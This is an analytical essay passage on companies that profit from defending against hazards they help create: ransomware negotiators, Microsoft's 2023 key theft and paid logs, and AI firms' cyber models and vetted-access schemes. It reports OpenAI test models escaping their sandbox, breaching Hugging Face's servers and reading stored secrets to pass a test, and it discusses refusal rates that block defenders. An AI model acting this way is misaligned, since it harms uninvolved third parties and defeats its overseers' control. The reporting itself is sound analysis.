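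Ransom negotiation is a credence good, because the client never learns the lowest sum the criminals would have accepted. A client who paid $15 million after a demand for $20 million might think the negotiator had done well, even if the criminals would have settled for $5 million. Martino's clients therefore had little chance of detecting his betrayal from the result.

Martino also carried out BlackCat attacks on five companies in 2023 with Kevin Martin, another DigitalMint negotiator, and Ryan Goldberg, who managed incident response at a different firm, Sygnia. One victim, a medical company, paid a ransom of about $1.2 million.

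Prosecutors charged Martin and Goldberg in 2025, and both pleaded guilty that December. A judge sentenced each of them to four years in prison in spring 2026, and Martino received 70 months in July. Authorities have seized $10 million of Martino's assets, including a food truck and a fishing boat, according to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Florida Ransomware Negotiator Who Extorted and Attacked Multiple U.S. Victims*. DigitalMint says it did not know about Martino's crimes, CyberScoop reported.

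### What separated the vendors from the racketeers

Consent is the most obvious difference, but it doesn't fully explain why governments prosecuted Protraf's founders and worked with Fortra. Penetration testers attack organisations that have asked them to, and Mirai's victims hadn't agreed to be attacked, but the Irish health service hadn't agreed either.

Tilly's test of control over the danger explains more. Jha could start or call off an attack and collect money either way. Fortra can't call off a ransomware gang and receives nothing when one uses a pirated copy of its tool. It may still benefit a little from the misuse, because ransomware gives organisations a reason to buy penetration tests, and those tests are more realistic when they use the same tools as criminals. That gain is probably small compared with the cost of tracking down pirated copies and the damage to the company's reputation.

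Knowing the customers gave only limited protection against leaks. Trenchant had the shortest customer list of any company discussed here, but its exploits still reached Russia through its own manager. Vetting is more useful for tracing a leak after it happens. Fortra's identifying marks can link an attack to a licence, and Fortra helps customers find out whether their licence has been stolen.

Disclosure lets other people build defences. Security companies could study Cobalt Strike once it was widely used, which may help explain why Beacon was already becoming less common before the court order. The value of Trenchant's exploits depended on secrecy, so nobody outside the company and its customers could prepare for them.

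Rival defenders also made dishonest ones less powerful. When the Mirai attack became too costly for Akamai, which was protecting KrebsOnSecurity for free, Google took over through a programme for journalists. In December 2023 the FBI offered hundreds of BlackCat victims a tool it had developed, so they could unlock their files without having to trust a negotiator. The Justice Department estimates that this saved them about $99 million in ransoms.

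Prosecution punished the clearest frauds, but slowly. Williams stole for three years, and Martino pleaded guilty three years after he began leaking. In the inequality, a prison sentence makes L very large for an individual. These cases are weak evidence about π, however, because they include only people who were caught. A negotiator who sold a single client's position and attacked nobody might have been much harder to find than Martino.

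## Microsoft: selling security for its own software

Microsoft helped take pirated copies of Cobalt Strike offline, but it also makes much of the software that intruders break into. Many companies and governments run Windows and keep their email and files in Microsoft's cloud. Microsoft also sells them Defender, which looks for attacks on their devices; Sentinel, which searches their activity logs for signs of an intruder; and Entra, which controls who can log in. The hazard is the flaws in Microsoft's own products, which the company doesn't want but, like every software maker, never fully eliminates.

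A software maker can easily start selling security. To run an email service, it already has to record who logs in and what they open, and the same records can reveal a thief. In 2002 Microsoft's founder, Bill Gates, told staff to choose security whenever it competed with new features. Microsoft later bought several specialist security firms and made security a line of business. SecurityWeek's *For Microsoft, Security is a $10 Billion Business* describes the company's rise from an embarrassment to a powerhouse in the field.

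In January 2023 Microsoft announced that its security revenue had passed $20 billion over the previous twelve months, double the figure of two years earlier, according to CIO Dive. It has rarely given a more precise figure since, and in August 2025 it still put the total at more than $20 billion, according to *Microsoft at Deutsche Bank’s 2025 Technology Conference* (2025). The research firm Futurum estimated over $21 billion for 2024, ahead of Palo Alto Networks, Fortinet, Cisco and CrowdStrike. These totals depend partly on how Microsoft divides the price of a bundle between its security tools and the other products in it.

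### The stolen key

In May 2023 a group that Microsoft calls Storm-0558, which has ties to the Chinese government, began reading the email of American officials. The fullest account is the *Review of the Summer 2023 Microsoft Exchange Online Intrusion* (2024) by the Cyber Safety Review Board, a panel of officials and outside experts that investigated major cyberattacks for the US government.

When someone logs in to a cloud service, the identity system issues a token, a piece of data that identifies the user, and signs it with a secret key. Email and other services accept any token with a valid signature. Anyone who has the key can make a token for any user without knowing the user's password.

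Storm-0558 had a key that Microsoft created in 2016 for consumer accounts. Microsoft had planned to retire it in March 2021 but didn't. Staff replaced such keys by hand, and after a major cloud outage linked to this process in 2021, Microsoft stopped replacing them at all. It had no alarm to alert staff to keys that were too old.

Even so, a consumer key should not have opened a government mailbox. But Microsoft had started listing its consumer and business keys in one place without properly updating the software that tells them apart. As a result, the stolen key gave access to essentially any account on Exchange Online, Microsoft's cloud email service. The intruders used it against 22 organisations and 503 personal accounts. Their targets included Commerce Secretary Gina Raimondo and the US ambassador to China, Nicholas Burns. They took about 60,000 emails from the State Department alone.

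### Paying extra to see the theft

The State Department discovered the theft before Microsoft did. On 15 June 2023 its security staff noticed something odd, and the next day an alert they had written, nicknamed Big Yellow Taxi, went off several times. The alert used a log that records each time a program opens an email, which Microsoft supplied only with a more expensive licence called G5. Few if any of the other victims had bought that licence.

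After the State Department reported the problem, Microsoft turned on the detailed logs for other known victims, but it had never collected their earlier records. The Commerce Department could therefore see only what happened from then on. Microsoft first told the department that the intruders had taken its data on 21 June, and later records showed that they had got in on 6 June. Britain's National Cyber Security Centre could not check Microsoft's account of earlier activity because the British victims lacked the logs too.

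Buying the more expensive licence would not by itself have let a customer detect the intrusion. The Board heard that few organisations studied this log in detail, while the State Department had three years' experience of building alerts from it. But even a skilled customer could not have detected the intrusion without the log.

Security software is a credence good, meaning that buyers struggle to judge it. Here the logs were also customers' only way to check Microsoft, because the failure was in Microsoft's own login system. By charging extra for the logs, Microsoft kept π, the chance of exposure, low for every customer on the cheaper licence.

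### What the Review Board found

The Cyber Safety Review Board concluded that the intrusion "was preventable and should never have occurred" and that Microsoft's security culture "was inadequate and requires an overhaul". Any of several ordinary precautions would have stopped or limited the theft, including regular key replacement, an alarm for old keys and software that told the two kinds of key apart.

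Microsoft accepted tokens that it had never issued. Other cloud companies' defenses show that precautions against this were practical. After Chinese hackers attacked Google in 2009, it rebuilt its login system so that, where possible, the system records every token it issues and can reject any it didn't issue. Amazon and Oracle had other protections against forged tokens.

The Board also criticised what Microsoft told the public. In a blog post in September 2023, the company wrote that the intruders had most probably found the key in a crash dump, a file that a computer saves when a program fails. Microsoft soon realised it had no evidence that the key had ever been in such a file. It admitted this to the Board in November but corrected the post only in March 2024, after repeated questions. Before the correction, it had told the Board that the errors were "not material". The Board disagreed,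 because customers who believed the post would have thought that Microsoft had found the flaw and fixed it. When the Board finished its review, Microsoft still did not know how the intruders had got the key.

In January 2024 Microsoft disclosed a separate attack in which Russian government hackers had broken into its corporate email. The hackers later broke into some of its source code. That June Microsoft's president accepted responsibility for every issue in the Board's report, according to New Hampshire Public Radio (2024).

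### Why a known flaw stayed open

An investigation published the same month by the American news outlet ProPublica helps explain how Microsoft came to put other priorities ahead of security. In 2016 Andrew Harris, a Microsoft engineer, began investigating a weakness in a product that lets employees reach all their programs with one login. An attacker who got into a customer's server could copy a key from it and forge tokens for the customer's cloud accounts, much as Storm-0558 later did with Microsoft's own key.

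Microsoft's security response team declined to treat this as a flaw, because an attacker would first have to break into the customer's server. Harris then suggested telling customers to turn off the single login until Microsoft had a proper fix. By his account, a product manager replied that this would inconvenience federal employees, could hurt Microsoft's chances of a multibillion-dollar Pentagon contract, and would give up an advantage over Okta, a rival seller of login software. Harris left in August 2020. Within months, it emerged that Russian hackers had used the weakness in the SolarWinds attack, whose victims included the agency that maintains America's nuclear weapons.

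Much of this account relies on the memory of Harris, who now works for Microsoft's competitor CrowdStrike. But three former colleagues remembered him describing the conversations at the time, and Microsoft did not dispute the findings. It said that several reviews had supported its assessment, which matched the industry consensus. That defence is partly reasonable, since the attack did require a break-in first, but Microsoft was also telling customers that the cloud was the safest place for their data.

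The stopgap would have needed little engineering. K, the extra cost of real protection, was almost entirely the sales Microsoft feared losing. The same was true for Monsanto when it chose not to hold back its dicamba-tolerant seed. Former Microsoft employees told ProPublica that product managers' pay depended on releasing new features, so a manager who spent a year fixing security flaws gained little from it.

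### What Microsoft changed

In July 2023, the month it disclosed the Storm-0558 theft, Microsoft promised standard customers the email-access log and more than 30 other kinds of record that it had reserved for premium subscribers, according to Dark Reading's *Microsoft Relents, Offers Free Critical Logging to All 365 Customers*. Federal agencies got them in early 2024, after a six-month trial. The premium version still keeps records for longer, according to Help Net Security's *Microsoft begins broadening free cloud logging capabilities*, which matters when an intruder goes unnoticed for months. In January 2025 CISA, the US government's cybersecurity agency, published a guide to using the new logs.

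Free logs probably did more than any other change to let outsiders check Microsoft, because thousands of organisations and the security firms they hire can now look for forged tokens. The logs are still useful only if customers have someone to read them.

Microsoft's larger response was the Secure Future Initiative, a company-wide programme to repair its own security, which it announced in November 2023. By April 2025 it had put in the equivalent of 34,000 full-time engineers for 11 months, according to Microsoft's *Securing our future* (2025). If an engineer costs $200,000 a year, that comes to about $6 billion, or nearly a third of a year's security revenue. Microsoft calls the initiative the largest cybersecurity engineering project in history. The technology site Thurrott rejected an earlier version of that claim in *Microsoft Delivers an SFI Progress Report*, because in the early 2000s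 the company had stopped development of its main products while it fixed security, and this time it did not. The Board had urged Microsoft to consider giving new features lower priority.

Microsoft also said in 2024 that it would tie part of its senior executives' pay to progress on security. This partly answers the complaint about incentives, but the managers in ProPublica's account were lower in the company, so the effect depends largely on whether their bonuses changed too.

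Microsoft's *July 2026 SFI progress report* (2026) counts three objectives as reached, three as nearly complete and twelve as well advanced. Microsoft's *Securing our future* (2026) gives the measurements:

- Login protection that resists phishing covers 99.97% of the combinations of user and device inside Microsoft.
- The company has closed more than 732,000 of its online resources to public access and removed 1.4 million unused apps.
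- It has added more than 100 ways of detecting attacks in a year, for a total of over 350.

These are large changes, and phishing-resistant logins block one of the most common ways into a company. But Microsoft chose the objectives and graded its own progress, and the figures measure precautions, much as regulators checked that Gramoxone contained the emetic without counting deaths. It would be better to measure how often intruders get in and how long they stay.

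Breaches have continued. In July 2025 hackers broke into organisations that ran their own copies of SharePoint, Microsoft's document-sharing software, by getting around a fix Microsoft had issued earlier that month. *Microsoft admits hackers accessed customers' private data* (Okunytė, 2026) reports that a breach of Entra in November 2026 exposed information about customers' accounts and their administrators' email addresses. That is far less serious than hackers reading a minister's email, though the addresses could help criminals write convincing phishing messages. We can't tell from two incidents whether Microsoft has become safer overall, because the number of attacks has also changed.

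### Security as an upgrade

GeekWire reported in July 2026 that some customers feel Microsoft has built a huge business fixing problems of its own making. The paid logs are the clearest example. Critics also object that Microsoft often sells security in bundles. Its E5 licence combines office software with security tools, and the newer E7 adds an AI assistant and a system for managing AI agents. Microsoft (2026) said on its July earnings call that these bundles had helped raise its revenue per user.

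A bundle can shut out a better product. If Microsoft sold three security tools for $6 a month each, or $12 for all three, a customer who wanted two of them would get the third free. A rival selling a better version of the third tool for $5 would have to persuade that customer to pay $5 more, even though Microsoft's version costs $6 on its own. In November 2024 several news outlets reported that the US Federal Trade Commission had opened a broad antitrust inquiry into Microsoft that covered its licensing terms and security products.

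Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, says that customers combine their security tools with Microsoft to reduce risk, complexity and cost. This has some merit, since tools that share data can connect a strange login with a strange download. The owner of the platform can also see attacks that nobody else can. After Microsoft cancelled the stolen key in 2023, it knew that any token signed with that key was forged, and it used this to trace the victims. The Cyber Safety Review Board found that only Microsoft could have identified most of them, and the FBI called its help critically important. Microsoft already had this visibility during the attack, but a customer had to tell it that something was wrong.

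Microsoft also faces competition in detection. CrowdStrike, Palo Alto Networks and others sell products that watch Microsoft's software, and they can gain customers when Microsoft misses something. Microsoft cites figures from the research firm IDC that put it first in protecting devices in 2024, a lead it could lose. This competition gives Microsoft a reason to make its detection tools work, so G, the extra profit from a defence that works, is above zero for Defender and Sentinel.

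### Who can repair the code

Rivals such as CrowdStrike might spot a forged token, but only Microsoft could cancel the key and correct the software that accepted the token. Microsoft did both within weeks, for every customer at once, which is the best argument for having the maker in charge of the defence. However, competition to detect attacks doesn't push Microsoft to make such repairs early. Customers often never learn about flaws in cloud services, because providers don't always publish those that require no action from customers. The Board recommended that they publish them all.

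Liability also puts little pressure on Microsoft. Software licences usually limit what the maker owes to roughly what the customer has paid, and exclude most indirect losses. Suppose a customer pays Microsoft $4 million a year, its contract caps damages at that amount, and a theft would cost it $100 million. A repair that removes a 1% yearly chance of the theft is worth $1 million a year to the customer but saves Microsoft at most $40,000 a year in damages. Across 1,000 such customers, the repair is worth $1 billion a year to them and at most $40 million to Microsoft. If it cost $100 million a year, Microsoft would lose money by making it, unless it expected a theft to drive many customers away. People whose private details were in the stolen emails usually have no contract with Microsoft at all.

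Customers seldom leave. Harris's former boss at Microsoft, Nick DiCola, told ProPublica that they tend to buy such products "forever". Moving a government department's email and logins to another supplier is slow and expensive. Microsoft's revenue grew 18% to more than $331 billion in the year to June 2026, so L, what the maker loses when a defence fails, was probably small next to the company's revenue, although the Board's harsh criticism did lead to expensive repairs.

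The Board quoted the US government's cybersecurity strategy, which says that "end users bear too great a burden for mitigating cyber risks". The Board recommended that cloud companies take responsibility for their customers' security, but there was no penalty for ignoring the recommendation.

Microsoft's newest security product, Perception, could make the company's income depend more on weaknesses in its customers' systems. According to Kovacs (2026), in *Microsoft Takes Perception Agentic Security Platform Out of Preview*, Perception uses teams of AI agents to simulate attacks on a customer's systems, investigate threats and help repair weaknesses, and parts of it went on general sale in November 2026. Microsoft said in July that it expected to charge by use. A customer with more weaknesses to investigate will then probably pay more, and some of those weaknesses will be in Microsoft's software.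 Microsoft also offers a free setting in its office software that replaces risky old options with safer ones, and each customer who turns it on should have slightly fewer weaknesses for Perception to find.

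## AI companies selling and funding defences against AI-enabled attacks

AI companies deliberately build the skill that makes their models dangerous to other people's software, because customers pay for it, whereas Microsoft never wanted the flaws that created a market for its security products. Anthropic described the hacking ability of Claude Mythos Preview, the model it announced in April 2026, as a direct result of the model's general skill at understanding and changing complex code.

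To repair a flaw, a programmer has to notice that a program can do something its author did not intend, confirm the problem by making the program misbehave, and then write a correction. An attacker also needs the first two steps, but then has to turn the misbehaviour into something useful, such as a way to read passwords. For example, Mythos Preview found a flaw in wolfSSL, a free library that billions of devices use to encrypt their connections, and built an exploit that would have let a criminal run a fake bank website that looked genuine. The exploit showed that the flaw was serious, and Anthropic reported in May that a patch was out.

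The same AI model can help both attackers and defenders, so an AI company has to separate the uses. One way is to screen requests with filters and train the model to refuse the riskiest ones. OpenAI's *Expanding Daybreak as the Cyber Defense Window Narrows* (2026) measured the effect on a set of requests for advanced attack work. GPT-5.6 Sol, a general-purpose model, completed 1.5% of them with its normal safeguards and 2.0% with the filters off. GPT-5.6-Cyber, which OpenAI trained to refuse less, completed 95.0%. OpenAI designed the test, which measures how often a model responds, not whether the response would work.

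Much of that gap comes from what the models are allowed to do rather than what they are able to do. The permissive model did better than the ordinary one at turning known flaws into working exploits, but worse on a test of finding flaws and writing them up, apparently because its reports were shorter.

Blocking suspicious requests can also stop defenders, because a request from someone investigating an attack can look the same as one from the attacker. Many defenders have met high refusal rates from the leading models, according to Axios' *OpenAI gives cyber defenders a less-restricted new model* (2026). The companies therefore also check who is making the request.

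### Who gets the less restricted models

Trusted access means that an AI company gives vetted users a more capable or less restricted model than the public gets. Anthropic itself chose the first members of Project Glasswing. The launch partners included Apple, Google, Microsoft, JPMorganChase and the Linux Foundation, and Anthropic also gave access to more than 40 other organisations that build or maintain important software. In June 2026 it added about 150 more organisations from over 15 countries, including some in power, water and healthcare, each of which first had to meet Anthropic's security requirements. It estimated that a major attack on most of its partners could affect more than 100 million people. The Financial Times reported that NATO and the European Union's cybersecurity agency also got access, according to SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic expands Project Glasswing cybersecurity program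 to 150 more organizations* (2026).

Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* describes the company's other scheme, which anyone with a paid account can apply to. An individual shows a government photo ID and may have to take a live selfie. An organisation gives its legal name, address and registration number, and one administrator applies for all its staff. Applicants describe their security work and accept the terms. Organisations also declare that they have protections such as two-step login and access keys replaced at least every seven days. Anthropic aims to decide on lowest-tier applications within two days. In larger organisations, an administrator must then switch on access for particular staff.

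The programme had a single level of access until October 2026 and now has three. OpenAI's scheme, Daybreak, has two.

| Tier | Who can apply | What it unlocks | Main checks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, Defense Access | Individuals and organisations | Incident response, malware analysis, confirming flaws | Identity, secure logins |
| Anthropic, Red Team Access | Organisations, up to 75 users | Penetration testing, writing exploits | Background checks, evidence of testing work |
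| Anthropic, Specialized Access | Organisations, up to 25 users | Attack tests on systems such as power grids | In-depth review with the US government |
| OpenAI, Daybreak Blue | Individuals and organisations | Fewer refusals for defensive work | Identity, plus a physical security key for individuals |
| OpenAI, Daybreak Red | Organisations | Models trained for security work, including exploits | Separate approval, stronger verification |

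OpenAI began with Trusted Access for Cyber, a programme for which it set aside $10 million in free credits. CyberScoop reported that Daybreak followed in May 2026 with three levels of model. OpenAI reorganised Daybreak into Blue and Red that August. OpenAI weighs an applicant's identity, the risks, the intended use and the applicant's ability to strengthen cybersecurity more widely. No contract or purchase guarantees approval. Access to the newest model, GPT-6 Cyber, requires a further approval on top of Red.

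Google was slower to explain how it chose who got access. When it announced a restricted security model in July 2026, it had published no selection criteria, according to TechRepublic's *Google Holds Back Gemini 3.5 Flash Cyber as CodeMender Enters Preview*. In September it started a wider scheme, Fairwind. *Proactive cyber defense for governments and enterprises* (Flynn, 2026) says that the scheme has more than 650 partners and that other cloud customers will get the public models. Google DeepMind's *Fairwind Program* lists governments, healthcare providers and telecommunications services among the priorities. *Google Launches Gemini 4 Argon With Guardrail-Free Access for Vetted Defenders* (Kovacs, 2026) reports that on 1 October Google released its new frontier model, Gemini 4 Argon, to Fairwind partners first and without the usual guardrails.

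All three companies have more control over their products than Fortra had over Cobalt Strike. Criminals kept using stolen copies of that tool because the copies ran on their own machines. Claude and GPT run on computers that the AI companies or their cloud partners control, so the company can cut off a user at any time. Anthropic also generally requires approved users to let it keep records of their activity so that it can look for misuse. A criminal would probably target an approved customer's account instead, which is why the schemes require physical keys and short-lived credentials.

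Vetting still has gaps. OpenAI's *Request Daybreak Access* acknowledges that its checks will not prevent all misuse. Anthropic's system enforces some of its rules, such as the limit on users, but organisations only attest that they follow others, such as running background checks on staff. Peter Williams, who sold Trenchant's exploits to a Russian broker, was the general manager of a defence contractor's unit and would probably have passed a background check.

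In August 2026 Anthropic also began to separate the defence from the hazard by limiting the model's output. Anthropic's *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders* (2026) describes products in which the model works behind a fixed interface. The customer gets a suggested patch or an alert and cannot request an exploit. This looks safer than handing over the model, and it lets the company serve many customers it has not vetted closely. But a list of unrepaired flaws is useful to an attacker. Anthropic lets customers scan code they own, a rule that is harder to enforce for open-source software, which anyone may copy.

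### Finding flaws faster than people can fix them

In the first weeks of Glasswing, Anthropic and about 50 partners found more than 10,000 flaws that they rated high or critical in severity, though Anthropic did not say how much code they searched. Cloudflare, which handles much of the internet's traffic, found 2,000 flaws in its systems, 400 of them serious, and its staff judged that the Claude model raised fewer false alarms than human testers. Mozilla fixed 271 flaws in one version of its Firefox browser, more than ten times as many as it had found two versions earlier with an older Claude model.

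These totals come from the seller and its partners. The results for open-source software are easier to judge because Anthropic published the numbers at each stage. Mythos Preview scanned more than 1,000 projects and reported an estimated 23,019 flaws, of which it rated 6,202 as high or critical.

| High- or critical-severity flaws in open-source projects, May 2026 | Number |
|---|---|
| Estimated by Mythos Preview | 6,202 |
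| Checked by people | 1,752 |
| Real flaws among those checked | 1,587 (90.6%) |
| Confirmed as high or critical | 1,094 (62.4%) |
| Reported to the projects | 530 |
| Patched | 75 |

Six outside security firms did most of the checking, and Anthropic did the rest. The model was usually right that a flaw existed, but it overrated the severity of nearly a third of the real ones. Anthropic projected from these rates that the 6,202 would include nearly 3,900 serious flaws. That projection is sound only if the 1,752 checked are typical of the rest. The 530 reported flaws are a slightly different group because some projects asked for reports without a prior check. The severity of those unchecked flaws is the model's own estimate.

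Only 14% of the reported serious flaws had a patch. Across all severity levels, Anthropic had reported 1,596 flaws to 281 projects and knew of 97 patches (about 6%), according to its public dashboard, as quoted on an open-source security mailing list (Coopersmith, 2026, *Anthropic's coordinated vulnerability disclosure dashboard*).

The security writer Bruce Schneier wrote in *Anthropic's Project Glasswing Update* (2026) that there was "something fishy about the data" and called Anthropic's refusal to release details a big problem. Anthropic says that details of an unrepaired flaw would help attackers. By custom, whoever finds a flaw waits 90 days before publishing it, or about 45 days after a patch if one arrives sooner, so outsiders can eventually check most of the claims. Anthropic also says the count was low because many reports were only weeks old and some projects repair flaws without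 announcing it.

The waiting period is a fair reason for secrecy in May, but it becomes a weaker one as the months pass. Reporting later how many flaws have been patched would be more useful than reporting that more have been found.

Anthropic also acknowledged that it was adding to an overloaded system. The volunteers who maintain many open-source projects were already dealing with a flood of poor AI-generated reports from other people, and some asked Anthropic to slow down. Serious flaws found by Mythos Preview took two weeks to patch on average. The 281 projects had received between five and six reports each, so a volunteer fixing them one at a time at that speed would need about eleven weeks, nearly all of the customary 90 days. Many of the flaws were minor and would take less time to fix, but projects also have other work to do.

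Companies that repair their own code move faster. Customers of Claude Security, Anthropic's scanning product, patched more than 2,100 flaws in its first three weeks, using a public model less capable than Mythos. Open-source projects are therefore short of people with the time and authority to change the code. AI can help them by drafting patches, as it does for many Glasswing partners, but someone who knows the project still has to decide whether a patch is safe.

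Finding a software flaw protects nobody until users install the repair. The best measure of this work would be how many attacks the repairs stopped, but that is hard to count for any preventive defence.

### How OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face

In July 2026 two OpenAI models broke into the servers of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets for other developers and had no part in what OpenAI was doing. OpenAI was testing how well the models, GPT-5.6 Sol and a research model it never meant to release, could turn flaws into working attacks. For the test, it had left off safeguards that customers' models have. The models were supposed to have no direct access to the internet, but they found a way out and targeted Hugging Face because they inferred that its servers might hold the answers to the test. OpenAI (2026) said that all the evidence pointed to the models pursuing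 the narrow goal of passing the test.

OpenAI's technical report came out in August. The models had run their own code on 41 of Hugging Face's production servers and downloaded four private collections of code, according to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026). They had also broken into OpenAI's systems, where they could read 956 stored secrets.

OpenAI had learned of the danger before anyone else, as makers usually do, but had not acted on it. A monitoring tool raised an alert on 27 June, and the staff on duty let the test continue. A month earlier, another team had seen models access the internet when they were not allowed to. OpenAI also found that its training had sometimes rewarded models for getting around obstacles in unintended ways. In the following weeks, Anthropic and Meta said their models had also hacked real systems during tests.

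Hugging Face caught the intruder before it knew whose models were responsible. To work out what had happened, its staff needed to analyse more than 17,000 recorded events. They first tried leading commercial AI models, but the providers' safeguards blocked them because the material was full of real attack commands. According to Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026), the staff then used GLM-5.2, an open-weight model, which anyone can download and run. They finished in hours a job that would usually have taken days. Hugging Face pointed out that the attacker had no usage policy to follow. It added that it was not arguing against safeguards, and that running the model itself had kept stolen credentials from leaving its systems.

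After the breach, OpenAI brought Hugging Face into its trusted access scheme. That was a sensible thing to offer a victim, and Hugging Face's chief executive thanked OpenAI for its collaboration. But OpenAI also encouraged other defenders to apply, and so was promoting its defence in the same announcement that admitted the harm from its hazard. Hugging Face, whose servers a great many AI developers rely on, got access only after it had been breached.

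Nothing suggests that OpenAI wanted the attack, so it would be unfair to equate it with the founders of Protraf, who attacked websites to sell them protection. But by Tilly's criterion of control over the danger, OpenAI is closer to them than Fortra is, because it ran the test, chose the safeguards, and could have stopped when the first alert came. The consequences for OpenAI are unsettled. By late August, Alabama's attorney general had subpoenaed the company, and other states had asked it to preserve documents.

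### Free credits and paying customers

The research firm Gartner expects worldwide spending on AI cybersecurity to reach $51.3 billion in 2026, up from $25.9 billion in 2025. *OpenAI debuts new cybersecurity-focused AI model* (Shao, 2026) describes this market as an important way for OpenAI to sell more to businesses. GPT-6 Cyber is OpenAI's fourth security model of the year, and the company's new chief revenue officer, Dali Rajic, comes from the security software industry. AI companies will get only part of the spending Gartner forecasts, and most of their income comes from elsewhere.

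Anthropic priced Mythos Preview at $25 per million tokens (fragments of words) that a Glasswing member sends to the model and $125 per million it gets back. It promised up to $100 million in credits to cover members' use during the trial period, and gave $4 million in cash to open-source security organisations. In August it added a $35 million fund for open-source security, also in credits.

OpenAI's offer is larger. *Daybreak for Frontline Defenders* commits $1 billion to cheaper access, training, technical support and partnerships for those who protect essential services. Fadilpašić (2026), in *OpenAI puts its money where its mouth is*, reports that the money will be provided as access to OpenAI's own models, for use within six months. A week later OpenAI said it would approve every verified government body for Daybreak Blue at half price, with Daybreak Red at the standard price.

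A gift of credits costs the company less than its face value and can work like a free sample. Suppose a hospital uses $100,000 of credits that cost the AI company $40,000 to supply. If half the hospitals given credits then buy the same amount every year, the company earns an average profit of $30,000 a year for each hospital it helped and recovers the $40,000 in about 16 months. The hospital still gets a defence it might not have been able to afford, and it can stop when the credits run out. Credits are less useful to volunteer maintainers, who are short of time. Cash could pay for that time, and Anthropic's cash gift was equal to 4% of its first round of credits.

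AI companies have a fairly strong commercial incentive to provide defences that work. A customer can reproduce a reported flaw, or hire someone who can, and will notice if most of the reports are wrong. In the first section's terms, G (the extra profit from a real defence) is well above zero. Customers can also compare suppliers, because Anthropic, OpenAI and Google all sell similar services.

R, the sales a company loses when the hazard shrinks, is harder to estimate. If a good enough scan found every flaw in a program, its owner could stop paying for scans. The evidence from Firefox suggests that this is some way off. After Mozilla fixed the 271 flaws it had found with Mythos Preview, researchers used GPT-6 Cyber, released in November, to find 81 serious flaws that nobody had known about. They also built working exploits for 948 flaws in the Linux kernel, the core software of many servers,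 and 588 of those flaws were new. Some of the Firefox flaws may be in newer code, but a stronger model finds things that a weaker one missed. Each new generation of models therefore gives owners a reason to pay for another search, partly because attackers may soon have a model as good.

That doesn't mean that AI companies gain by doing the work badly. They can do it well and still expect the demand to return.

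### Biological defences that nobody can fully test

AI companies also fund defences against biological attack, because a model that helps a scientist design a medicine might help someone else make a weapon. OpenAI has invested in Valthos and Red Queen Bio, two start-ups working on such defences. The nonprofit OpenAI Foundation planned to spend part of its 2026 budget on protecting society from AI risks such as biological threats, according to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Nonprofit Names Leaders, Aims to Spend $1 Billion in 2026*. The foundation said it would do this through outside grants and programmes, which, unlike investments in start-ups, do not have to earn a return.

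Defences against biological attacks are harder to judge than defences against software attacks. When a model is used to find a possible software flaw, anyone with a copy of the program can confirm it the same day and, after the repair, check that the attack no longer works. Nobody can do this with a vaccine or detector for a germ that does not yet exist.

Laboratories can test parts of such a defence, for example by trying a detector on harmless substitutes or checking whether an antibody blocks known strains. Those results may not predict how the defence would perform against an engineered germ spreading through a city, and no ethical trial can test that. ICI's emetic for paraquat had the same problem, because only real poisonings could show whether it worked.

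Suppose a working biological defence costs $6 million more to develop than one that only looks convincing, that buyers can't tell them apart, and that only a real attack would expose the difference. If the chance of an attack is 1% a year, the chance of exposure over five years is about 5%. The penalty for exposure would then have to exceed about $120 million for the working defence to be more profitable, and a small start-up could go bankrupt after an attack instead of paying it. By contrast, a software company that sold useless scans would probably lose its customers within months.

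An AI company that funds biological defences can still do good, but the public has less reason to take its word for how well they work. This gives governments and foundations a reason to pay for tests by people who have no stake in the product, including a trial run of the whole response, from the first alarm to the delivery of medicine.

### A head start from companies in the race

The best argument for letting AI companies supply the defence is that they see the danger first and can hold back the model that poses it. In May 2026 Anthropic wrote that no company, itself included, had safeguards strong enough to prevent serious misuse of a model like Mythos, and so it had not released one to the public. It gave the model to defenders first, and by August it had released Claude Fable 5, a public version that blocks security work attackers could also use. OpenAI likewise delayed a model called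 Astra after tests showed it had reached critical hacking ability. Monsanto could also have held back its dicamba-tolerant seed, but it sold the seed before regulators had approved a spray to go with it.

The companies also argue that somebody else would build these models anyway. In June Anthropic expected many other companies to have models as capable as Mythos within 6 to 12 months. OpenAI's result with Astra came two months later, and by October Google had given vetted defenders access to Gemini 4 Argon. If Anthropic had stayed out, defenders might have had to face such models a few months later without any warning. That is a good argument for sharing a finished model with defenders, but a weaker one for training it, because every company in the race can say the same about the others. Sellers of the same Bt toxin had a similar problem with refuges, and the answer was a rule that applied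 to all of them.

Another point in the companies' favour is that fixing software at the source protects people who never pay. When Mozilla fixes a flaw in Firefox, everyone who updates the browser is safer, whereas dicamba-tolerant seed protected only the farmers who bought it.

AI companies sell protection against a danger that they increase by competing to build stronger models. A hospital's computers need more protection now than they did before Mythos, even though the hospital has changed nothing. As more organisations use strong models for defence, attackers have more reason to get them too, and organisations without them become the easiest targets. Hugging Face advised other defenders to have a capable model ready before an incident. This is good advice, but it also helps companies that sell such models.

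Companies that sell protection against AI-enabled attacks also describe the danger. OpenAI called its August announcement a response to a narrowing "cyber defense window". In September it cited an essay by its president, Greg Brockman, and an industry-wide open letter, both of which urged companies and governments to act together quickly. The breach at Hugging Face showed that the danger is real, but security is a credence good, so a company that describes the danger can easily oversell the protection. A reader's comment under Schneier's post repeated a blogger's stronger complaint, that reporting flaws without supplying patches looked like "pressure to pay for protection". The accusation doesn't fit the open-source reports well, because Anthropic sends them free and maintainers can act on them without buying anything.

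The remaining objection is that private companies are choosing who gets protected. Anthropic favoured organisations whose failure would hurt the most people, which is a defensible rule. It consulted the US government about whom to add, and the government also helps it review applications for the highest tier. An electricity company outside the US might reasonably worry about that, even though the June group came from more than 15 countries. Anthropic can also narrow or withdraw anyone's access at its sole discretion if it sees a breach of its policies, and rejected applicants can seek a remedy only by applying to Anthropic again after seven days.

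Security firms need the strongest models to serve their clients, but the companies that grant access now sell competing products. Anthropic requires separate approval for each service a firm offers customers, and OpenAI doesn't allow customer-facing use under ordinary Daybreak approval, though it has a partner programme. University scientists who wanted to test Bt seeds were in much the same position with the seed companies. Security firms have more choice, since they can go to a rival AI company or run an open-weight model, as Hugging Face did. Both defenders and attackers can use open-weight models without anyone's approval.

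## How AI companies' safety work on their own models is checked

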